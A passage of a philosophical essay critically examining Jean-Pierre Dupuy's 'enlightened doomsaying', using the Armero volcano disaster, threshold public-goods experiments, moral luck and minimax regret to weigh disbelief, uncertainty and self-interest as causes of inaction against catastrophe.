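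Dupuy and Grinbaum see the same mistake in climate politics. Some people argue that a strong economy would certainly help if a climate disaster came. Others reply that strengthening the economy makes the disaster more likely. Dupuy and Grinbaum expect the first argument to win because the benefit it describes is certain if the disaster happens, while the second concerns only the disaster's probability.

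This may well happen, but it has little to do with disbelief. The people in the experiment had no reason to doubt the 75% chance of going home with nothing, but they handled it badly. Dupuy and Grinbaum also mention that people tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose, which would explain inaction more directly. Prevention usually means a certain loss now, while the catastrophe is an uncertain loss later, so someone who believes the forecast may still prefer to gamble.

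The second experiment, which they attribute to the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, concerns a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A test for it wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Respondents were asked how likely someone with a positive result is to have the disease. Most, including doctors, said 95%. The right answer is about 2%, because among a thousand people the test will flag roughly 50 healthy ones along with the one who is ill. Most people get this right when the question uses numbers of people instead of probabilities.

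Dupuy and Grinbaum infer that the human mind is built to count cases and so is of little help with an event that happens only once. That may be true, but the respondents made the opposite of the mistake Dupuy's argument requires, because they took a 2% danger for a 95% danger. People who treated warnings of catastrophe the same way would believe far too many of them.

Dupuy and Grinbaum use these experiments and Ellsberg's urns to explain disbelief. They argue that people need information, or past experience of something similar, before they can act. A unique event provides neither, so people do nothing if they are allowed to. But a lack of information is a form of uncertainty, and if uncertainty causes the disbelief, Dupuy can't also say that uncertainty isn't the obstacle.

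### The Yamuna and Nevado del Ruiz

They also give two examples of real disasters. The first comes from a study of squatters living in the bed of the Yamuna river in India. Floods there did more and more damage despite timely forecasts, which the study attributed to "a distinct attitude of indifference towards the warnings". Dupuy and Grinbaum don't say how many people ignored the warnings or what reasons they gave. A family might believe a forecast but stay because leaving would mean losing its home, and this could look like indifference. Monsoon floods also recur, so this was hardly a unique event.

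The second example is the eruption of Nevado del Ruiz, a volcano in Colombia, on 13 November 1985. It melted part of the ice cap and sent mudflows down the valleys. One of them buried the town of Armero and killed about 22,000 people. Dupuy and Grinbaum quote a question from the National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991), a chapter of an American inquiry into the disaster: how could so many people be caught by surprise, despite accurate risk assessments and "intensive efforts at public education"? They don't answer it, as if the answer were obvious. *The Warning Period* attributes the surprise mainly to causes other than disbelief.

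Scientists had foreseen the danger. According to an earlier chapter, *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*, from the National Academies Press, Colombia's geological institute published maps in October and November showing that an eruption would completely inundate Armero. The institute put the chance of catastrophic mudflows at 100% if the volcano erupted. But it couldn't say when that would happen, and it noted that earthquakes like those it was recording had accompanied large eruptions only about a quarter of the time. The last deadly mudflow had been in 1845. A 1985 civil defence booklet told Colombians what to do about a dozen or so hazards but didn't mention volcanoes.

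On the day of the eruption, ash began to fall on Armero at about five in the afternoon. By some accounts, a priest and the local radio told people to stay calm and indoors. The Red Cross reportedly ordered an evacuation by radio at about half past seven, but the inquiry found no report of a systematic effort to warn residents. A storm kept cutting off the electricity. The main eruption began just after nine. The regional director of civil defence tried to radio the town at a quarter to ten but couldn't get through. The mud arrived after eleven. Many residents could have walked to safety in less than half an hour.

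The mayor comes closest to Dupuy's description. When the mud swept him away, he was reportedly saying over his radio that he didn't think there was much danger. But he seems to have lacked knowledge more than belief. When people told him about the mud, he reportedly pictured something slow that would leave plenty of time. Other officials expected only ash, or a flood like a recent one. Many residents were asleep and had heard nothing since the afternoon, so they aren't examples of people who knew and didn't believe.

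The National Research Council blames several things:

- the warning system was unfinished, and a meeting about how to pass warnings on to the public was due two days later;
- until observers saw the mudflows, nobody could be at all sure that an evacuation was necessary;
- the advice about the ash was the opposite of what people needed to hear;
- the responsible officials didn't understand what the eruption meant for the town, and so discounted the threat.

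In *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, the volcanologist Barry Voight (1990) describes a long period of institutional scepticism, which ended when a small eruption on 11 September made the danger credible. The authorities then prepared intensively, but they weren't willing to pay for an early evacuation or risk a false alarm, and the scientists couldn't tell them when a major eruption was imminent. Voight attributes the disaster to "cumulative human error". Disbelief had delayed preparations by months, and the authorities turned out to need a couple more days. By November, though, they were held back mostly by uncertainty about the timing and by the consequences of being wrong.

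Fleming's principle fits this case only in part. On the last evening the remedy was a short walk uphill, which should have made the danger easy to admit. But without a date for the disaster, the remedy was to evacuate the town for weeks or months. Dupuy could reply that officials who really believed in a one-in-four chance of losing the whole town wouldn't have worried about a false alarm. That reply is fair, but the Armero case offers little support for his argument beyond it.

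The volcano became restless again in 2023, and the government asked people to leave. Medina (2023), in *Despite rumblings, Colombia volcano survivor skeptical of repeat disaster*, reports that many of the 57,000 residents of the danger zone refused. William Suarez, a 73-year-old survivor of the 1985 mudflow, said of the warning, "I just don't believe that". This is disbelief in the literal sense, but Suarez had lived through the earlier catastrophe, so Dupuy and Grinbaum can't attribute it to a lack of experience. Some of his neighbours stayed because they feared that thieves would take their animals, and the government arranged to move about 80,000 animals.

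### Believing in the danger and still not paying

Participants in an experiment by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg could hardly disbelieve in the catastrophe, because the experimenters controlled it and announced it in advance. The experiment, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying any chips, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

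When everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight out of ten groups reached it. All ten reached it when the threshold was still 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, the average total fell from 151 chips to 77. Nine groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 93% chance of it. Groups that knew neither the threshold nor the loss did about equally badly.

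Suppose the threshold is 150 and everyone is contributing 15 chips. A student who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the student who buys it. She also gets her €0.05, so she would pay €1 for a benefit of €0.20. The chip is worth €2 to the group, but she does better by leaving it for someone else to buy.

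Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when the threshold is known, the prospect of catastrophe enforces a climate agreement. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* applies this to large emitters such as China and the United States. Each would find it worthwhile to cut its emissions if it were confident that enough others would too, but only if they know where the threshold is.

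The same arithmetic gives the amount of uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of R chips, an expensive chip is worth buying as long as 15/R + 0.05 is at least 1, so R can't exceed about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students, again in groups of ten.

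| Possible thresholds | Groups out of ten that were sure to avoid the loss | Students who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. In the third row, every group suffered it. Reducing the range from 100 chips to 20 therefore saved hardly anyone, but reducing it by ten more made a great difference.

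These results count against Dupuy's claim in its 2003 form. The students understood the game and knew that they would lose money if they contributed too little. Those who faced an uncertain threshold in 2012 proposed higher targets than the others, about 166 chips against 152, but contributed half as much. Uncertainty and self-interest together were enough to stop them. But some details support Dupuy. Uncertainty about the size of the damage made no difference, so a lack of certainty isn't an obstacle in itself. The uncertain threshold did harm only because ten people were deciding separately. A single person deciding for the whole group would have done best to buy 200 chips.

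The experiments' design left no room for disbelief, so they can't show that it is unimportant outside the laboratory. The students also knew the odds, so they faced nothing as unfamiliar as Dupuy's catastrophes. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports a similar experiment in which cooperation suffered most when the players didn't know how likely the possible thresholds were.

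Early warnings might help by narrowing the range in which the threshold could lie. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a game in groups of six over ten rounds. The threshold could be anything from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it was within 30% of $120, and others that it was within 10%. Only the more precise warning increased cooperation, and even those groups didn't reliably avoid the loss. Real warnings of tipping points are seldom nearly that precise.

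### Doubt as a reason to wait

Outside the laboratory, people who would lose from a precaution can also deliberately exploit uncertainty. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) collects fourteen histories of neglected hazards, including asbestos. In 1898 a British factory inspector reported the harm done by asbestos dust, but Britain did not ban the last type still in use until 1999.

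Benzene is another example. In 1978 American regulators reduced the workplace limit for benzene from ten parts per million to one, after studies had linked it to leukaemia. The oil industry sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit because the regulators hadn't shown that the risk at the old one was significant. They didn't restore the lower limit until 1987. This delay didn't depend on anyone finding leukaemia unbelievable. The industry had a financial interest in the doubt, and under the law the doubt was a reason to wait. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration rules out this excuse, so the precautionary principle is right about the obstacle in cases like this one.

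The agency had picked hazards that turned out to be real, so its histories can't show how often it is wise to wait. To address this, a second volume in 2013 examined 88 cases described as false alarms. It identified only four in which governments had clearly taken precautions against a danger that turned out not to be real, including saccharin and the swine flu epidemic that the American government expected in 1976. Many of the other dangers were real or still disputed among scientists.

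Four out of 88 is an impressive figure, but it counts only false alarms that governments acted on, and governments that hesitate for a long time will act on few of them. Armero's officials had been told there was a three in four chance of no large eruption.

### The ozone layer, and what would have made a difference

Treich used the Montreal Protocol as an example of delay, but it also shows that governments can act before the science is settled. In 1985 British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. Scientists were still arguing about its cause in September 1987, when governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments were fairly slow to agree, taking thirteen years from the first warning, but uncertainty and disbelief did not prevent them from doing so.

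Fleming would have expected this, because by then the chemical companies thought they could make substitutes. But self-interest would lead to the same result. A company with a substitute to sell has less reason to deny the danger and less reason to oppose a ban, so we can't tell from this case whether Fleming's explanation or self-interest mattered more.

Barrett and Dannenberg emphasise the treaty's trade restrictions, which penalised countries that didn't join. A country will want to join if it expects enough others to do so and would lose more from the restrictions than it would gain by letting others make the cuts. A known threshold has the same effect in their experiments. Governments can write a trade penalty into a treaty, but they can't decide how precisely scientists will locate a threshold.

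One way to compare the explanations is to ask what would have happened if everyone had been fully convinced of the danger. In Armero, believing in the danger earlier would probably have saved thousands of people, because the authorities would have finished their warning system before November. Being convinced would also have made a difference to Suarez, though perhaps not to neighbours who were worried about their cattle. It would have done little about benzene, because the companies that had to pay were not the people who got leukaemia. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments in Magdeburg were already convinced of the danger.

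Disbelief is therefore most important when a single authority or household could protect itself, and would willingly bear the expense if it took the warning seriously. Climate change, the case Dupuy and Grinbaum have most in mind, is mostly different, because each country bears the whole cost of its own emissions cuts but gets only a share of the benefit, and nobody knows exactly where the thresholds are. Self-interest and the lack of coordination explain more of the inaction than disbelief does, and uncertainty makes both worse. Disbelief still matters at an earlier stage, because somebody has to take the danger seriously enough to propose a treaty with penalties.

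## Judging a risky decision by how it turns out

Dupuy's remaining objection to the precautionary principle concerns how people should judge a government when disaster strikes even though it believed the danger was real, studied it and decided the odds were good before going ahead. Sainteny reads the Barnier law as ruling out any judgment based on what scientists found out later. Dupuy and Grinbaum say that reasoning about probabilities and all current methods of decision-making have the same restriction, and they think it leaves out part of the ethics of gambling with catastrophe.

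They find the missing part in moral luck, the idea that how we judge an act morally may properly depend on results the agent did not control. The British philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the expression in 1976, and the American philosopher Thomas Nagel replied under the same title. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) quotes Williams as saying he had expected the phrase to suggest an oxymoron.

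### The urn, the driver and Gauguin

Dupuy starts with an urn in which two thirds of the balls are black and one third are white. A player has to bet on the colour of a ball before seeing it. She should bet on black every time, although she knows she will lose about one bet in three. If a white ball comes out, she loses, but she was still right to bet on black.

Dupuy then describes a man who drinks too much at a party and drives home in the rain. He brakes too late at a red light and skids past the pedestrian crossing. If nobody is there, he only gets a fright, but if a child is crossing, he kills the child. Dupuy says that the law, and above all morality, will judge the man differently in the two cases. He thinks this holds even if the driver was sober and had nothing to reproach himself for.

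In the third example, which comes from Williams, a painter called Gauguin leaves his wife and children for Tahiti, hoping to become a great artist there. He can't know beforehand whether he has the talent. Williams argues that if anything justifies the choice, it will be his success. Dupuy says it would be "incredibly reductive" to call this a bet.

Dupuy infers from these examples that later information can change whether an act was right, even though it can't change whether a bet was rational. A principle based on probability would therefore leave out something essential to moral choice under uncertainty.

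The urn also differs from the road in that the player has to bet and risks only her own money. Suppose instead that she could have declined, and that she bets her neighbour's savings without asking. The neighbour has a complaint even if black comes out, because she shouldn't have been betting at all, even though black was still the better colour. Likewise, nobody needs later information to see that the drunk man shouldn't have been driving, whoever was on the crossing.

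Gauguin's case doesn't fit Dupuy's contrast very well either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Williams held that failure would show that Gauguin had been *rationally* unjustified. If so, later information can affect judgments of rationality too, and the urn example doesn't mark a boundary between rationality and morality.

Williams also counted only luck intrinsic to the project. If Gauguin had injured his hands on the voyage and never painted again, that would have been extrinsic bad luck and wouldn't have shown that he was wrong to go. This restriction suits Dupuy, because industrial civilisation might be discredited by a climate disaster it had caused but not by a meteorite that destroyed it.

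### Whether results should count

The main objection to moral luck is the Control Principle, according to which people are answerable only for what depends on factors under their control. Suppose two assassins fire, and one misses because the victim trips. Both did everything they could to kill, so by this principle they are equally to blame.

The sober driver is Dupuy's weakest example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two careful drivers, one of whom kills a dog that runs into the road. People are reluctant to blame him more than the other driver, though they expect him to react differently. Williams described a similar case in which a truck driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, explains that Williams called the driver's feeling "agent-regret", which is distress at a result that someone caused but isn't morally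 responsible for. The driver may feel terrible for the rest of his life without having driven badly, so his feeling doesn't show that the result made his conduct morally worse.

The drunk driver is a better example, because most people would blame him more if he killed the child. But the philosopher Michael Zimmerman has a way to explain this without moral luck. A successful murderer is responsible for more things than a failed one, because he is responsible for a death, but both can be equally blameworthy. The same would apply to the drunk driver.

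Evidence also suggests that people who judge by results partly misjudge the odds. In an experiment reported in *Moral Hindsight*, people who knew that an action had caused harm judged it less permissible than people who didn't yet know the outcome, while those who knew it had caused no harm judged it more permissible. Knowing the outcome also changed their estimates of how probable the harm had been, and these estimates were systematically related to their moral judgments. Someone who thinks a disaster was bound to happen will naturally blame those who risked it. Nautilus' *How Considering False Histories Changes Our Moral Judgments* describes a 2014 study by the psychologist Heather Lench and colleagues, who found that most people reject moral luck in principle but rely on it in practice.

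Nagel argues that we should take moral luck seriously because it's very hard to get rid of. Luck affects people's circumstances and character as well as the results of their actions. A man who collaborated with the Nazis might have led a harmless life if his employer had sent him to Argentina in 1929. His character, too, came from genes and an upbringing he didn't choose. If people are responsible only for what they control, Nagel says, the area of legitimate moral judgment shrinks "to an extensionless point".

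This is a serious problem for the Control Principle, but it isn't enough to support Dupuy's argument. Nagel shows that anyone who applies the principle consistently will blame nobody. He doesn't show that results should count, and he thought the problem had no solution. Someone could accept that luck affects people's characters and circumstances, and still refuse to let it affect how they judge a decision those people have already made.

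Dupuy (2010) makes a narrower claim in *Penser les événements extrêmes*. He says it is "not unreasonable" to judge an action only in retrospect when its consequences are extremely uncertain, calculating probabilities is impossible or pointless, and nobody can rule out a catastrophe. The drunk driver doesn't meet these conditions, since the dangers of drunk driving are well known. His narrower claim is easier to accept, but it doesn't show that hindsight is the only standard left, because we can still use maximin to condemn such a gamble in advance.

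Dupuy also admits that people have used moral luck to excuse terrible things. At the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, the defence lawyer said that people receive the highest decorations for such crimes if they win and are hanged if they lose. Dupuy doesn't explain how his use of the idea differs from the lawyer's. One answer is that mass murder is wrong whatever its result, so the result can matter only for acts that were defensible when people chose them.

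### From a painter to humanity

Dupuy extends the argument from Gauguin to the whole human race. Humanity, "taken as a collective subject", has chosen to develop its powers in a certain way. The choice may lead to irreversible catastrophes, or people may find ways to avoid or survive them. Nobody can tell which, so the choice can't be judged yet, but people can already anticipate that the judgment will depend on what happens. Dupuy concludes that there is still time to make sure that future generations can never say "too late!", which would mean that no human life worthy of the name was possible any more.

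Dupuy illustrates this with posters Greenpeace displayed at the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit. They showed the leaders of the day ten years older, apologising for having done nothing when they could have prevented a climate catastrophe. He also quotes Hans Jonas, who wrote of feeling an "anticipatory remorse" for what will happen long after we are gone.

Gauguin's choice differs from humanity's gamble in several ways. He made one decision, whereas industrial civilisation grew out of billions of decisions, and most people had little say in its direction. He would also live to learn whether he had been right. The people who might suffer from humanity's gamble did not take it, so they are more like Gauguin's wife and children. Williams allowed that success might justify Gauguin in his own eyes without justifying him to everyone he had hurt.

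Elsewhere, in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy writes that our responsibility "is not addressed to future generations", whose happiness he doubts we can really care about. He thinks we owe it to ourselves to keep the future open, because if it closed, human history would lose its meaning in retrospect as well. This helps with the worst case, extinction. A theory that relied on the verdict of survivors couldn't be applied there, because nobody would be left to say "too late". But the claim about the meaning of history is a separate argument that doesn't depend on moral luck.

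The larger problem is that moral luck can justify a risk as well as condemn it. If success can justify Gauguin, it can also justify a civilisation that takes enormous risks and survives them. Gauguin could have stayed at home and avoided any reproach from his family, but Williams didn't conclude that he should have. Dupuy needs a further reason to think that people should avoid the bad verdict instead of trying for the good one. The obvious reason is that the possible loss far outweighs the possible gain, and people can say that before they know the outcome.

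Judging by results can also discourage precaution, as the fear of a false alarm did in Armero. Dupuy agrees with Jonas that it would be very unjust to mock people for raising an alarm if things then didn't turn out so badly. The result counts in their favor if their warning prevented the disaster. But if no disaster was ever coming, they can be defended only by what they had reason to believe when they gave the warning, a standard Dupuy finds inadequate.

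### Using hindsight in advance

An official can't base a decision on a verdict that nobody can give yet, but she can work out how people would judge her decision under each outcome. In *Hypothetical Retrospection*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2007) offers a method for this. He asks decision-makers to imagine looking back from each possible future, especially the one in which their choice would be hardest to defend. They should choose an option they could defend in every future or, if there is none, the option whose worst case is least indefensible.

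Hansson's method uses only the information available when the decision is made. A factory owner who installs a fire alarm in a temporary building may never need it, but he is right to install it because there could be a fire. If there is a fire, he may regret not buying a far more expensive sprinkler system, even if that was the right decision.

Hansson asks people to imagine the future and then judge the decision by what they know today. He argues that imagining the future makes them take the consequences more seriously. He points out that a company responsible for a fatal accident seldom defends the accident as an acceptable part of maximising total utility, even if it used that reasoning beforehand. Hansson's method keeps the most useful part of Dupuy's argument but drops the claim that later facts can make a decision wrong. It may not extend as far into the future as Dupuy wants, because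 Hansson expects it typically to exclude the distant future, where the effects of a choice become too uncertain to compare.

### Minimax regret

Decision theorists have a simpler way to anticipate regret. The minimax regret rule, which they usually credit to a 1951 article by Leonard Savage, doesn't use probabilities. For each option and each state of the world, the decision-maker works out how much worse off she would be than if she had chosen the best option for that state. She then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The example of a government that must allow or restrict a new technology gives these figures:

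| | Harmful | Harmless | Regret if harmful | Regret if harmless | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −1,000 | +10 | 998 | 0 | 998 |
| Restrict | −2 | −2 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Under both minimax regret and maximin, the government should restrict the technology. But minimax regret counts missed benefits. If a harmless technology would bring in 2,000 instead of 10, the largest regret from restricting it would be 2,002, so the government should proceed under minimax regret but still restrict the technology under maximin.

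The rule also corrects a one-sided use of regret in climate policy. Dupuy and Grinbaum describe a "no-regret" strategy that rejects any environmental spending that might prove unnecessary. In the table, this strategy would avoid a possible regret of 12 by accepting a possible regret of 998.

If the government has a probability p that the technology is harmful, it can compare the average regrets, which are 998p for proceeding and 12(1 − p) for restricting. It should then restrict if p is above about 1.2%, as in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Anticipating regret therefore changes the decision only if the government stops weighting outcomes by their probability.

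Giving it up has a drawback. Suppose the government could also rush the technology into use everywhere, which would yield −3,000 if it is harmful and +1,500 if it is harmless. The largest regret is now 2,998 for rushing, 1,490 for proceeding normally and 1,502 for restricting. Rushing has the largest regret of the three, yet adding it as an option changes the recommendation from restricting to proceeding. The imaginary epidemic that caused trouble for maximin is a problem here too. Adding it to the original table raises restricting's largest regret to 1,010, so the rule recommends proceeding however unlikely the epidemic is.

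Dupuy's argument takes account of who caused a disaster, which these figures leave out. The table gives the same regret for failing to stop a meteorite as for causing an equally bad disaster, but the victims of the second could blame their ancestors for causing it. They might also care about things that nobody had put in the table. Dupuy and Grinbaum expect moral norms to change as new facts come in, whereas Hansson tells people to judge by the values they hold now.

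However, Dupuy doesn't explain how to choose when every option could draw reproach. Descendants might complain that their ancestors denied them a cure or left them poor, and he gives no way to weigh this against "too late". He may also be too confident about what they would say. He believes catastrophes soon come to seem normal, and people who grew up after one might not know what they had lost.

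## What Dupuy proposes instead of precaution

Dupuy wants people to anticipate their descendants' reproach while they can still avoid it. He thinks precaution can't achieve this, because it presents the catastrophe as one possibility among many, and people find it too easy to believe in the others. His alternative, enlightened doomsaying, is to treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future. But if people then prevent it, it was never part of the future. Dupuy's answer to this difficulty begins with how people react to forecasts.

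### Forecasts that stay true once people hear them

As Dupuy explains in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), the French traffic service Bison futé warns drivers how bad traffic would be if they kept to their plans, so that they will change those plans. Clear roads don't make the warning false, because it only described what would otherwise have happened.

A forecaster who wants to predict how many cars will actually come has a harder task. Suppose 10,000 drivers intend to take the coast road, and six of them change their minds for every ten cars she announces. If she announces 10,000 cars, only 4,000 come. If she announces 4,000, then 7,600 come. The only number that stays true once drivers have heard it is 6,250. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, and Dupuy argues that anyone who publicly announces the future has to look for one.

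Dupuy's favourite example is the French system of national planning, as its director Pierre Massé conceived it. He borrows the economist Roger Guesnerie's description of the planners as wanting an image of the future optimistic enough to be desirable and credible enough to trigger the actions that would bring it about. If steelmakers, builders and railways all expect the economy to grow by 5% and invest accordingly, it may well grow that much. They all treat the figure as given, although they know they are producing it themselves. Dupuy calls this way of thinking "projected time". He contrasts it with "occurring time", the ordinary decision tree in which people choose between many possible futures.

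Dupuy and Grinbaum give a psychological reason for avoiding the decision tree. They cite the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who concluded that people are reluctant to think through each branch because doing so requires them to briefly assume something that may be false. This helps explain why lists of scenarios fail to move people, but it doesn't show that a single, fixed disaster would move them more. A forecaster can also describe one scenario vividly without calling it inevitable.

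Dupuy and Grinbaum also doubt that hope would be enough. Suppose the best policy, by ordinary expected utility, is a period of hardship followed by a rosy future. They think voters wouldn't accept the hardship for the sake of that future, so announcing it wouldn't bring it about. People often notice the value of something only when they fear losing it, which Jonas called the "heuristics of fear".

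### Why the maxim needs an accident

Fear creates a problem that the French planners didn't have, because people who fear a forecast may act to make it false. In *Diabolical Diagramming*, a comparison of Dupuy with the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, Shores (2022) recounts Dupuy's reading of the biblical story of Jonah. God told Jonah to warn the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days. They repented, God spared them, and the forecast turned out to be false. Dupuy thinks Jonah had first run away because he foresaw this.

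Neither simple forecast is a fixed point, because people may prevent a catastrophe that forecasters announce, or relax and let one happen after forecasters say there won't be one. Dupuy first adapts Guesnerie's description into a maxim for doomsayers: obtain an image of the future catastrophic enough to be repellent and credible enough to trigger the actions that would prevent it. He admits that this maxim refutes itself, and amends it by adding "barring an accident". People then coordinate on a future in which they avoid the catastrophe unless there is an accident, which is what they still have to fear.

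Ordinary probabilities are enough to show why the exception is useful. Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening if nobody worries about it, and people take more precautions when forecasters announce a higher probability. If forecasters announce a probability w, the real probability falls to 0.5/(1 + 1,000w).

| Probability announced | Probability after people react |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
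| 0.01% | 45% |
| 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

Only the third forecast is true once people have heard it. An announcement of zero can't be true then, so Dupuy is right that a truthful forecast must allow for the catastrophe. But this example doesn't require a new theory of time. The future branches in the usual way, and the forecasters only have to account for how people will respond to the forecast.

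The example also shows a conflict between telling the truth and preventing the disaster. Forecasters who exaggerated by announcing 50% would make everyone safer, as long as people kept believing them. Dupuy finds the same conflict in Jonas, who wrote that people prophesy doom to keep it from coming true. On that view, an effective prophet has to announce a future he knows won't happen, whereas Dupuy wants the prophet to be truthful as well.

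### What the accident's weight does

Dupuy gives the accident a very small weight, ε. In the English version of his argument, given at Stanford in April 2005, he says that deterrence works with a probability of 1 − ε *because* there is a probability ε that it doesn't. He denies that this is a tautology, though it sounds like one because the two probabilities must add up to one, and points out that the claim isn't true when ε is zero. If deterrence never failed, the catastrophe would have no place in the future, and people would have nothing to deter them. He also holds that the accident is already part of the future, like a slip of the pen in a written text, and not merely a possible branch that people may or may not take.

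Dupuy (2021), in *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, quotes the American strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought that nuclear deterrence worked well partly because of a "lurking fear" that it might fail. This explanation is plausible, but it requires only that people fear failure. A town can maintain its dykes for centuries because people are afraid of a flood that never comes. Brodie's explanation therefore needs ε to be greater than zero only in people's minds, whereas Dupuy needs it to be greater than zero in the future itself.

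Actual failures do help in the criminal law, where people see what happens to those who break it. Dupuy accepts that nuclear weapons can't work this way, since even one failure would be too many. In 2020 he suggested that near misses might take the place of failures. The world came very close to nuclear war dozens of times, and Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, concluded that it had survived by luck. Dupuy wonders whether these scares also protected people from complacency. They may have, but surviving dozens of scares could just as easily convince people that the system is safe.

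The size of ε causes more trouble. Dupuy wants it to be as small as possible, and infinitesimal for a catastrophe such as a world nuclear war. But if people respond to how probable a danger is, an infinitesimal probability will hardly move them. In the table, announcing a probability of 0.01% leaves the real one at 45%. For his method to work, people have to respond to the catastrophe as inevitable and ignore how little weight it has. Their motivation then comes entirely from the inevitability, and ε only keeps the forecast from being false.

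### Inevitable but not certain

Dupuy criticises the French "collapsologists", who expect industrial civilisation to collapse, for announcing the collapse as certain. One of them, the former environment minister Yves Cochet, put it at 2030, give or take a few years. Dupuy objects that such announcements discourage people from acting and so make the disaster more likely. He also says that collapsologists wrongly credit him with the idea, which he calls absurd, that people have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe if they are certain it will happen. He agrees with the philosopher Karl Jaspers that people who are certain of war help to bring it about, and that people who are certain of peace drift into war through carelessness.

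When Dupuy calls the catastrophe "necessary", he does not mean that it is certain. In his *Introduction for The War That Must Not Occur*, he writes that monumental catastrophes are bound to occur once they become possible, but people may be able to postpone them for ever. The 2003 article explains how both could be true. A catastrophe may never happen, and it becomes necessary only by happening, but from then on it will always have been necessary. A passage of his in The Philosophical Salon similarly describes the event as both a destiny and a contingent accident.

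Dupuy claims that a catastrophe, if it happens, will have been inevitable. This avoids fatalism, but it weakens the warning. A mayor who is told this about a flood learns nothing about whether to build a wall. He will be frightened only if he takes "inevitable" in the usual sense, which Dupuy rejects.

Dupuy's latest image for his method is more practical. It comes from Philip K. Dick's story *Minority Report*, in which three seers predict crimes and one sometimes disagrees with the other two. Dupuy proposes that prophets of doom should announce that people will avoid the catastrophe, but keep the catastrophe in the background, like a dissenting opinion that a court publishes alongside its ruling. A climate panel could follow this advice by predicting that governments will avoid the worst and publishing a detailed account of how they might fail. That would be useful, although a good risk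 report already contains something close to it.

### Is ε a probability?

Dupuy has given different answers about whether the weight ε is a probability. In 2003 he wrote that one may want to quantify the probability of the accident, and called that probability ε. But in their 2004 paper on nanotechnology, Dupuy and Grinbaum wrote that the weight "is not the objective probability of the catastrophe" and has nothing to do with how often it occurs. They repeated this in 2005. Dupuy treated ε as a probability again in his Stanford talk a few months later, so he hadn't simply changed his mind.

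In 2020 Dupuy also ruled out treating ε as a subjective probability, a reading that could have reconciled these texts and that the two joint papers don't explicitly exclude. He argued that probabilities apply to alternatives, one *or* the other, whereas the fixed future contains the catastrophe *and* its absence. He compares this to a quantum particle in a superposition of two states. The comparison doesn't help much, because physicists can test quantum probabilities by preparing the same experiment thousands of times, and Dupuy thinks the new catastrophes are unique.

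Suppose ε is a probability after all, and is 1% for each of the threats humanity faces. The chance of escaping 70 independent threats is then 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49.5%. To raise that chance to 99%, people would have to reduce ε to about 0.014% for each threat. They could postpone catastrophe forever only if the risks kept shrinking quickly. If the first threat had a probability of 1% and each later one was half as likely as the one before, the chance of escaping them all, however many came, would be about 98%.

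If ε were a probability, an official could also use it to decide how much to spend. If the catastrophe would cost 10 million and a measure would reduce ε from 1% to 0.5%, the measure is worth up to 50,000. But this is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which Dupuy criticizes precaution for concealing. If ε isn't a probability, he avoids that criticism, but the official can't use it to decide whether to spend 50,000 or 50 million, or even to tell whether last year's spending made anyone safer.

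It may be most useful to read ε as advice never to declare a danger over. People who have avoided a catastrophe for fifty years should go on behaving as if it could still happen. This is sensible advice that people can follow without a number, but they still need some way to decide how much vigilance is enough. Dupuy and Grinbaum propose a procedure for this.

### Ongoing normative assessment

Dupuy and Grinbaum describe ongoing normative assessment as "a practice, rather than a principle". They intend it for everyone from a single scientist or research group to an entire informed society, as part of their usual work. Participants use research and public debate to agree on an image of the future, then treat it as given when they make their own decisions. Dupuy and Grinbaum call this image a focal point. They want institutions to provide one for the climate, as existing institutions already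 do for the economy.

The 2004 paper gives no worked example of a society using the procedure, but suppose a coastal city tried it. Scientists, residents, firms and the council would first agree on a description of the future. According to the paper, this description should include a future good enough to work for and credible enough to bring about, such as a dry and prosperous city in 2050. It should also include a repellent future credible enough to make people prevent it, such as the sea breaking through the old harbour wall. People won't believe the first image if it is too cheerful, and they will do nothing if they think the city is beyond saving.

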